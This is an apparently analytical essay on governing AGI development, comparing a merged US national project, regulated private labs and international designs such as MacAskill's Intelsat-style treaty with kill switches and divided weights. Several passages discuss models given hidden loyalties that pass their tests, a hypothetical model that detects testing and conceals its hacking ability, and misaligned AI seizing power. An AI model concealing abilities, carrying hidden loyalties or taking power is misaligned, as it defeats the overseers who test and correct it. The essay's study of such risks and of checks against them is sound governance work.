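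Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. At least in public, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to get there before the United States, and neither country has imposed the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even loosened its export controls, letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues blame much of the talk of a race on American technology companies, which have a commercial interest in it. They warn that China may feel compelled to join in if the United States insists that a race is under way.

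Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, but this picture fits the aims of China's known programmes. It might reassure supporters of a national project, since a rival that isn't racing is easier to beat, but such a rival also has more room to speed up. If Chinese developers were already working as fast as their chips allowed, an American merger could hardly make them go faster. As things stand, the Chinese government could still merge companies, move chips from other uses into AGI research and stop developers from publishing their weights.

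The shortage of chips limits what China could gain from this, though better access to American chips would ease that limit. In the earlier example, an American merger would lengthen the lead only if China's speed-up stayed below one third. Nobody has a good estimate of how large that speed-up would be. Before committing to a merger, the American government could have analysts estimate how much compute China could pool and how quickly.

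Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China would go further and attack. Chinese officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But governments have risked war with nuclear powers before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. An attack would be most likely if China could see that American AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

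Much depends on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligent opponent. Chinese leaders who agreed with him would have less reason to attack, and American leaders who agreed would have less reason to race.

### Would leaders use a lead to slow down?

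A lead makes AI safer only if the people in charge are willing to give some of it up. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the US government would want to do so. They write that the Trump administration says it is pursuing global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. In September 2026, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States would stay ahead of China.

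The administration's record is a little better than that suggests, given its export controls on two Anthropic models and the September safety accord. Officials will evidently restrict a particular model that alarms them. But neither step required the United States to use up its lead by letting China catch up.

Other leaders have stopped in the middle of a race, as NASA did after the Apollo fire and OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, but both were responding to an accident that everyone could see. Less encouragingly, the Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered. A project to build superintelligence would have to slow down before its worst accident, based on test results that its own staff might dispute.

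Forethought warns that the reason for founding a national project could make it harder to use the project's lead for safety. Politicians who had merged an industry to beat China would struggle to explain why the project had paused. Suppose regulated companies have an eight-month lead and there is an even chance that officials will make them spend half of it on safety. On average, that gives two months for safety. A national project with a 16-month lead and a one-in-five chance of spending half of it on safety would average only 1.6 months.

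A government can also make the race less dangerous without giving up any of its lead. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment methods with rivals, since no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is harder if the method also makes AI more capable, and harder still for a project that keeps all its research secret.

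A project's founding rules would be the best early evidence of whether its leaders meant to slow down. A legal requirement to stop when certain tests fail, with someone outside the project judging the results, would be a good sign if it still applied when intelligence agencies reported that China was close behind. The USCC's 2024 recommendation included no such requirement.

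## Who would control a national project, and what could restrain them?

A law that orders a national project to stop after a failed test works only if someone can enforce it against the project's leaders. In the United States, the president would head the project, acting through a cabinet secretary or a director. Company executives might keep running the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner expects, but a few people would still decide what to train and who could use it. Critics of centralisation fear power concentration, in which a small group controls AI that others can't check.

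### What a merger removes

Forethought's note on a single Western project describes several ways in which a merger would concentrate power. The most direct is the removal of competitors, who have the skill to recognise abuse at another company and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also forces each developer to convince customers that its AI serves the user rather than its maker, a pressure that a monopoly does not face.

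A merger would probably also leave everyone outside the project with worse AI. Competing companies sell their best systems early and cheaply to avoid losing customers to rivals, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. At present, the public would have worse chatbots. In a few years, the executive branch might have AI for analysis, legal work and hacking that is far better than anything available to the newspapers, courts and opposition parties whose job is to watch it.

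The project would also grow closer to the executive, because a president can't work closely with five developers at once but could easily do so with one. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

A careful government could reduce these problems by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It could also restrict the project's right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. Forethought objects that such rules are policies, which leaders can reverse. The project would lose nothing by breaking its own access rule unless somebody punished it, because it wouldn't have rivals to take its customers, as a company that hoards its best model does.

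Forethought's best guess, held with great uncertainty, is that centralising AGI development is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. This depends partly on the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which Hadshar and her co-authors put below 10 per cent, lower than many people do. Someone who put it at 40 per cent and thought the government incapable of regulating several companies could accept everything they write about power and still favour centralising. They say they would reconsider if somebody designed a project with really robust checks, but they haven't seen such a design.

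### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst form of power concentration. Coups have always needed people to help carry them out. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks towards the Russian parliament, but elite troops refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, plotters no longer need people who might refuse.

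Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three ways this could happen. First, leaders could openly replace their staff with AI that obeys them personally, whatever the law requires. Second, somebody with access to training could give a model a hidden loyalty. The model would pass its tests, be deployed in the armed forces or the civil service, and act on that loyalty only when the person it secretly served chose. If it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses any human at hacking, weapons design or strategy, and use it before anyone else caught up.

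| Route | What makes it easier in a national project | What makes it easier in private companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | The president already commands the army and the civil service, and can order them to adopt the project's systems | A chief executive can replace most of the staff with AI, but has no army to automate |
| Hidden loyalties | Few outsiders have the skill or the access to find them | With weak vetting, an executive or employee could plant them, even in systems sold to the government |
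| Exclusive access | No domestic competitor has a similar model, and nothing forces the project to sell its own | A company can keep its best model for itself, usually until a competitor catches up |

A national project therefore looks more dangerous than private development on open loyalty and exclusive access, but less so on hidden loyalties, at least while companies' security is poor. Rival companies may, however, be the most likely to discover a hidden loyalty. Competition might also fail to prevent exclusive access if AI research speeds up sharply, because a lead of a few months might then be enough for one company to do what it liked. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute.

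The dangers of human coups and runaway AI may be linked. A comment beneath *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and can't easily have other people controlling it at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. So even people who worry only about alignment have reason to care who can give the AI orders.

### The constitution or the company board

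Aschenbrenner would reply that relying on private companies is the reckless choice. He writes in Situational Awareness that it is radical to bet on chief executives who wield military power and hope they become benevolent dictators. Democracies have long put elected governments in charge of the armed forces. He considers it an enormous achievement that the state has more military force than anyone else, since people can then settle their disputes in court instead of fighting.

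He also rejects the idea that many owners of superintelligence would keep one another in check. He argues that the American military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, but constitutional checks restrain it, and that nobody proposes making nuclear weapons safer by giving several companies an arsenal each. He adds that companies have such poor internal controls that an unvetted employee could misuse a superintelligence unnoticed.

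Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-established institutions more than untested designs. The main untested design in AI was OpenAI's non-profit board, which had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the new board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

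Aschenbrenner also doesn't want to copy the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He thinks Congress should know about the project and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. Private companies would develop the civilian uses once the initial danger had passed. He admits that almost no one has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* partly supports his position. It argues that if the first AGI project might grow into a kind of world government, governments should lead it rather than a company, and preferably several democracies rather than one.

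The constitution earned its good record while presidents needed people to carry out their orders. Aschenbrenner fears a chief executive who no longer needs willing staff, and that fear applies equally to a president whose drones, analysts and prosecutors are AI. He lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards, but their refusal can't stop an order that no general has to pass on. The Harrises favour preparing a national project, yet they write that the constitutional mechanisms "weren't built to handle the extreme power" of superintelligence.

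Competition between companies hasn't been tested against superintelligence either, and a company that pulled far ahead would not answer to voters or Congress. Aschenbrenner is right to prefer a government with working checks to a company with none. But a country that regulates several competing developers keeps some of the checks that government and competition each provide. The state can prosecute the companies, and the companies can sue the state, as the steel companies successfully did under Truman in 1952. A merged project under the president's direction would have no independent owner with a reason to sue.

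### Seven safety features

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a centralised American project is the most detailed available. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and on rules from nuclear power, aviation and intelligence work. She takes no side on centralisation and doesn't address power concentration, except to ask for an emergency plan against a coup inside the project. Her seven features are therefore meant mainly for honest leaders under pressure. The last column below shows how leaders who wanted to escape them might get around each one.

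| Feature | What triggers it | Who decides | How a determined leader could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The end of a quarter, a set increase in compute, or the appearance of a listed ability | Technical staff report, under requirements that the board can impose | Keep the list short, or skip the test that would reveal the ability |
| Pauses | An employee's alarm, a checkpoint, or an order from the president | A duty officer halts the run; the board decides whether it resumes | Continue at a second site that the rules don't cover |
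| Board oversight | A larger training run, or a new use of a model inside the project | The board, by supermajority for the riskiest steps | Appoint allies, dismiss critics or leave seats empty |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Each major stage of training and use | Auditors judge the precautions; a separate team estimates the risk | Dismiss the auditors or classify their findings |
| Geopolitics division | A rival's progress, or one of five planned crises | Political leaders, on the division's advice | Pass on the alarming intelligence and bury the rest |
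| Verification research | Nothing; it starts with the project | A national laboratory does the research; political leaders decide whether to seek a treaty | Starve it of money |
| Limits on automated research | Plans to let AI do more of the research | The board approves the limits | Understate how much AI is speeding up the work |

The reporting rule uses "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more operations. In 2025 OpenAI's policy required new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold one. During a 16-fold increase, OpenAI would have to run four rounds of tests, Anthropic two and Google DeepMind only one. Staff would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to warrant stopping the project.

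Employees who disagreed with their managers could use a procedure modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the dispute. In the AGI project, a surrogate could speak for the objector, who would stay anonymous and could appeal. Managers would have to help resolve the objection, whereas many government dissent channels only ensure that somebody reads it.

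### Stopping and restarting

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by sending a request to a duty officer, much as any worker at a Toyota plant can pull a cord to stop the production line. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and would have no contact with the model during their shift, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer halt would need approval from higher up, and the board would make the final decision. The president could order a halt but not a restart.

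The time lost to employees stopping work looks modest, although project leaders might object that nervous staff would do it all the time. If 500 people had this power and each raised one false alarm every two years, with each halt lasting an hour, the project would lose 250 hours a year, or about 3 per cent of its time. Restarting a large run would add to that, and a spy could stop work deliberately, but neither seems likely to make the loss large.

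Restarting is much harder. The staff must present a safety case before and after the first stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Nuclear designers, for example, have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable case for a model much more advanced than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Following her rules could delay AGI for years. Politicians who founded the project to win a race might not realise that they had agreed to such a delay.

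The pauses depend on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse would model its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject. Congress would give the AGI board binding authority, like that of the commissioners who head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its members might still be dismissed, as President Trump dismissed one of those commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A law protecting members from dismissal would help only if the courts upheld it.

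The executive can also block or dismiss the auditors who oversee it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who monitored American reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. The Pentagon already has an inspector general, but the defence secretary may block an investigation on national security grounds if he explains the decision to Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. That September a federal judge found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

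Even honest leaders would struggle to enforce the limit on automated research, because the speed-up is difficult to measure. If AI made development 30 times as fast, people would need to do at least 30 times as much checking in the same period. The project would soon run out of reviewers, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard cap on the speed-up. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to show whether a project had exceeded a cap of, say, twofold, and a leader could choose whichever end of the range suited them.

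### A bad test during a close race

Suppose a project is two-thirds of the way through its largest training run. A junior researcher finds that the model can tell when it is in a test and then conceals part of its hacking ability. On the same morning, intelligence analysts report that a Chinese laboratory is only eight weeks behind. If the project followed Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, events might go like this:

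1. The researcher asks the duty officer to stop the run, and the duty officer does so without consulting anyone.
2. Within an hour she sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams, who repeat the test and confirm the result.
3. By the evening the board and a senior official have the report.
4. The risk team puts the chance of losing control at about 3 per cent if training resumes now.
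5. The training staff can't produce a safety case, because a model that hides its abilities makes their tests unreliable.
6. Three of the five board members vote to resume anyway. A supermajority requires four, so the pause continues.

The board is supposed to judge only technical safety and leave strategy to political leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that no clear line separates the two. A member who hears about the eight weeks will probably tolerate more risk, and people who want to resume will make sure that every member hears about them.

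They might also be right. Suppose a three-month pause would cut the project's own risk from 3 to 1 per cent, but a rival that finished first would run a 10 per cent risk. Assume too that the project is certain to win if it resumes now. If *p* is the chance that the rival overtakes it during the pause, the total risk of pausing is

10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) per cent.

Pausing would bring the risk below 3 per cent only if *p* is below two ninths, or about 22 per cent. If the eight-week report is accurate, *p* might be 70 per cent, and pausing would raise the risk to 7.3 per cent. If the Chinese laboratory is really a year behind, *p* might be 5 per cent, and pausing would lower the risk to about 1.5 per cent. The right decision depends almost entirely on whether the intelligence report is accurate, which the board has no power to investigate.

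Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep the geopolitics division apart from the people building AGI, who have a motive to exaggerate a rival's progress. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to think that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. But she suggests putting the division in the Department of Defense. If the defence secretary also ran the project, the separation would be weak because both groups would report to the same person. A second agency could make its own estimate of rivals' progress without seeing the division's.

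Her plan for a long pause is to tell China about it, show verifiable evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a non-proliferation treaty. A rival eight weeks behind might agree to stop, or it might see a chance to win. A president unwilling to take that risk could replace one of the two dissenters to get the fourth vote, or order the duty officer to restart the run. If he gave that order, the board would depend on the staff to refuse it, and by then AI might be doing most of the staff's work.

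The Harrises propose a lighter version of the board. Several leaders, each responsible for a different area, such as strategy, security or control of the AI, would have to approve major decisions. An ombudsman with technical expertise and some authority over development would report directly to the project's leadership. This would be quicker than the board, and the people who knew most about China would decide jointly with those who knew most about the model. In the invented case, however, everyone with a veto would work for the person who wanted to resume.

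They also recommend borrowing from the nuclear chain of command, in which commanders in the field make some decisions and the president makes others. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. An officer who controls a missile can do little except aim and launch it, whereas someone with access to a superintelligence can type any instruction. The project would therefore need a way to check instructions before the AI acted on them. If a model became very persuasive, nobody should be allowed to talk to it alone.

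### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Secrecy weakens all of these restraints. Each additional person who knows how a model works makes a leak to China more likely, but overseers can't object to what they don't know about. The Harrises recommend that overseers talk directly and constantly to the project's researchers. They write that some companies use their policy teams as a "smokescreen" to filter what the government learns, and that dozens of people on both sides have privately complained to them about it. They also want protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems.

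American law gives whistleblowers patchy protection. A 2013 law covers government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", according to Hastings-Woodhouse, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely it is. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would also protect people who report security flaws that could let somebody steal AI technology. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the bill's most important feature is that it protects people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right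 on Its First Try* mentions a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower protections.

Grassley's bill has gaps even for private companies. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) approves of the bill's many reporting channels, which include any member of Congress, but notes that it covers a danger only when the employer has failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill may leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, though these evaluators are among the people most likely to notice a problem.

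A national project would open a larger gap. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an employer as a "person engaged in commerce" who pays workers. OpenAI or Anthropic would fit that definition as contractors, but a government laboratory might not, because courts normally assume that "person" in a statute excludes the government. A leader could also silence an employee by withdrawing their security clearance. Courts rarely review that decision, and on a project where every job needs a clearance, losing it would have the same effect as dismissal.

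### Courts and Congress

Courts have trouble supervising what they are not allowed to see. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report, establishing the modern state secrets privilege. The report, which later became public, described poor maintenance of the aircraft and contained no secrets about the equipment. A national AGI project could use the same privilege to hide an accident, a power grab or carelessness.

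Judges are also slow. The ruling on the inspectors general took eight months, and Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted nearly two months before the Supreme Court ended it. Even the shorter delay would use up nearly all of the eight weeks in the invented case.

Congress has a stronger tool in its control of funding, because a project that needs new money every year has to keep legislators satisfied. It could lose that control if the project sold AI services and funded itself from the income. Forethought's proposed restriction on the project earning money would help preserve Congress's control, and private companies could still sell products based on the project's models. Congress could also require the risk team to send its estimates directly to a few members with security clearances on the same day the president receives them.

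### Leaders who can't or won't judge the risk

Good rules do little if the people in charge don't understand AI. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against choosing board members only for their publications on machine learning. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. She suggests recruiting from independent bodies such as METR and Redwood Research. An opponent could object that such a board would be too pessimistic. Because experts disagree so widely, a president could also choose five well-qualified people who were certain to approve every training run, and the Senate would struggle to justify rejecting them.

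The director's job might also attract the wrong person. The Harrises point out that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up more powerful than any leader in history, though nobody had chosen the appointee for that role. Aschenbrenner wants government involvement "regardless of the Administration", so his case depends on institutions strong enough to withstand a bad administration. Fixed, overlapping terms for board members would at least stop a new president from replacing them all at once, if the courts allowed members to be protected from removal.

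All these arrangements have to be in place before the project produces anything powerful. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Written rules could not do so. A partial safeguard would be to limit the project to the first stage of training and the safety tests, and to require it to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. A leader who broke the rules would then face outsiders with AI nearly as good. Sharing the models would also give spies more places to steal them from, so the companies would need much better security than they have now.

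## Could several countries develop AGI together?

In an international project, several governments would sponsor and oversee AGI development together. One of the main arguments for this is that a president can dismiss an auditor or replace a board member but can't dismiss a foreign government. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill writes that most of the benefit would come from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship, and from a monopoly on AGI that would let the project slow down without losing its lead. The drawbacks would be more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets.

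### CERN, Intelsat and the time they took

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The physicist Louis de Broglie called for a shared European laboratory in December 1949. Twelve countries signed a founding convention in July 1953, it came into force in September 1954, and the first accelerator started up in 1957. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes CERN's creation to the cost of accelerators, which had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results. An AGI project that had to keep its model weights secret could not meet that publication requirement.

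Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the timetable for Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961, and Congress passed a law in August 1962. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

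The negotiators took only two years because they were few and put off the hardest questions. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. In return, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and took the management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

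The Intelsat satellite negotiations took about two years, which would still be too slow if AGI arrived in 2027. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes an emergency alternative, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed an agreed threshold and invite other countries to draft treaties.

### Four designs

| Design | Members | Votes | Money | Site of the compute | Development outside the project |
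|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Open to every country | No rule | No figure | One secure site, perhaps in Singapore | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Allied partnership (2024) | The United States, allied democracies and companies | The United States decides after consulting the others | Hundreds of billions of dollars | One cluster in the United States | Legal, but the partnership gets the best chips first |
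| CERN for AI (2025) | The EU and its close partners, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Board of national representatives; possible supermajority, size undecided | €30–35 billion over three years | Several European hubs | Legal |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine founders; others can buy in | By equity, with 52% for the United States | No fixed budget | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Needs permission above 10²⁷ FLOP |

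*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the strictest proposal, a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its researchers would first try to build models as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only after succeeding, and if the proof failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs to anyone else.

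Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave political feasibility aside. They also set no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide whether a model was safe enough to build on, and the whole design depends on that decision. China and the United States could both be members and might disagree.

Belfield rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage. His partnership would grow in five phases:

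1. The United States, its allies and leading companies agree on funding and a site, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster, train one frontier model as a pilot, and give members access to it.
3. If the pilot works, they repeat it with a larger cluster, every one to two years.
4. Private and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, which later passes on its old ones.
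5. The partnership becomes the place where rivals check compliance with arms-control agreements.

His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied money and a private contractor, and which became notorious for delays and overspending. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It ranks second on security and last on feasibility. But its rankings on safety and resistance to misuse depend partly on having several decision-makers, and in his design only the United States decides, though allies could complain or leave.

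The partnership would also be slow. If planning and the pilot took two years and one larger round took another two, companies would keep racing each other for four years before the partnership absorbed them. Belfield warned that large algorithmic improvements would weaken his case by reducing countries' need to share costs. That has largely happened. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed so little compute that many middle-sized countries could afford the hardware on their own.

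*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory in response to Europe's weakness in AI. The laboratory would study how to make AI reliable, build applications, and eventually be able to work on the most advanced systems. It would publish its early models, license riskier ones to selected companies, and run the most dangerous itself. The think tank rejects CERN's legal form, an intergovernmental treaty, because it would take too long. It prefers an EU "joint undertaking". The joint undertaking for the EU's shared supercomputers started work ten months after it was proposed.

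### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill sets a high bar for AGI: AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. His founders are the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. They would divide the project's equity like this:

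- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal shares and half by population;
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. Countries in good standing would receive profits, paid access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Selling shares widely is somewhat like open global investment, a plan to spread ownership of private AGI companies across many countries.

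The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would favour helpful abilities over dangerous ones. Members could train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP only if the project approved and inspectors could confirm that the models would not become meaningfully able to automate AI research.

The list of founders has odd gaps. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. France, a nuclear power with its own AI industry, is also missing. Even a founder needs more than 1 per cent of the investment to get a board seat. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent by the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent and not get one.

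### Could the United States outvote everyone?

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. According to MacAskill's summary, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The allies therefore seem to have a firm veto over decisions such as when to deploy a model.

The vote on its own may give them no veto at all. Companies can buy equity but can't vote with it, and equity that nobody has bought yet casts no votes either. The reserved 10 per cent probably casts none, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and most of the countries receiving this equity might not be members. The American share of the votes would then depend on who bought the 23 per cent:

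| Who holds the 23 per cent | If the reserved equity votes | If the reserved equity casts no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries hold all of it | 52 of 100, or 52% | 52 of 90, or 57.8% |
| Other countries hold half | 52 of 88.5, or 58.8% | 52 of 78.5, or 66.2% |
| Companies hold it, or nobody has bought it | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | 52 of 67, or 77.6% |

The project would start in the bottom row, before any shares were sold. The United States has more than two thirds of the votes in that row, whether or not the reserved equity carries votes. If it carried none, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to bring the American share below two thirds. Until then, only the founders' consent would restrain the United States.

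The draft treaty in the appendix does not require that consent. Major decisions, including amendments, need only two thirds of the "vote share". Read literally, the treaty would let the United States choose the developer, deploy a model and amend the treaty without any ally's support.

On another possible reading, equity without a vote still counts towards the total. The United States and all eight allies would then have 67 per cent between them, barely more than two thirds. If companies held the 23 per cent and the reserved equity cast no vote, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block every major decision. Depending on how the sentence is read, it could therefore give the United States full control or give even the Netherlands a veto. MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and this one is easy to fix. The treaty could require founders' consent, or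 copy the real Intelsat's rule, which required American votes plus a fixed number of votes from other countries and would work however many shares the companies bought.

A harder problem for safety is that the treaty treats starting or pausing a training run as an ordinary decision, while major decisions include deployment, the release of weights and limits on what the AI is trained to value. Two thirds of the votes must approve a general scaling policy, which could contain rules about pauses. Within that policy, the United States would decide by itself whether to continue after a bad test result.

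### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill adds two physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them, so that nobody could unlock them without six of the nine founders.

He suggests dividing the key using Shamir's secret sharing, a method from cryptography. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Any two points on the line are enough to calculate that height, but one point reveals nothing about it. So if three people each hold a different point, any two of them can recover the key together. Six points are needed to determine a curve described by a polynomial of degree five, so each of the nine founders could hold one point on such a curve, and any six could recover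 the key.

This protects a stored model better than a running one. Ordinary chips need the weights in readable form, and half the chips would be on American soil. An operator who physically controlled those chips might copy the weights once the founders had unlocked them for legitimate use. The kill switches would then be little help, because the United States could run the copy in private data centres outside the project. The contractor's staff would also know how to train a replacement.

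Belfield describes a stronger version, in which chips block any large training run until every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. Engineers would first have to design this feature and build it into a new generation of chips.

Kill switches also create risks. If each of nine governments' switches had a 1 per cent chance a year of being triggered by mistake or by a hacker, the project would face about a 9 per cent chance of at least one false shutdown that year. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of his note, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. His milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, so the American half would keep running even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

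### Why would the United States join?

MacAskill argues that a joint project would give the United States shared costs, foreign researchers, a secure supply of chips and protection against abuse of power. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If investors paid for everything except the reserved 10 per cent, the American share would be 52/90, or about $578 billion, and others would pay $422 billion. But the biggest American technology companies already plan to spend more than the American share in 2026 alone, and private investors could also buy shares in an all-American project.

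Chips are a better reason. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Japanese, German and South Korean companies supply other essential parts and materials. MacAskill suggests that these countries could threaten to withhold supplies, sell to China instead, or start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Belfield thinks such a rival could at least slow an American project down, but doubts that Japan and South Korea would defy the United States, which protects them from China. The threat also weakens with time, because a ban on new machines wouldn't affect chips already installed, and these might be enough if AGI is only a year or two away.

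The United States joined Intelsat without foreign pressure, even though it could have built the satellites alone. It needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and it wanted to win over poorer countries before the Soviet Union did. An AGI project needs no ground stations, and the present administration talks about winning. MacAskill thinks American leaders would give up more for a joint project if they expected an intelligence explosion. But they would also value sole control more, so the same belief might make them refuse to join.

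Allies have simpler reasons to join. None of the other eight founders has a developer close to the frontier, so they would give up little by accepting a ban on outside training, and without the project they might have no say over AGI. MacAskill advises them to agree among themselves before approaching Washington. European governments did this in 1964, which sped up the talks and strengthened their position.

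### What would stop it from leaving?

The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. Enforcement is a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes, and the other members together would have at most 48 per cent, so they could not lawfully vote to punish the United States for breaking the treaty. American presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

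The arrangement would be interim, and members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's interim arrangement worked in the allies' favour because both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. With AGI, that lead could grow, and Germany and Japan might enter the second negotiation in a far weaker bargaining position than the United States.

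The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but, as Belfield notes, the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Forethought's 2025 paper leaves open whether anyone could hold a member to its commitments once that member had a decisive advantage.

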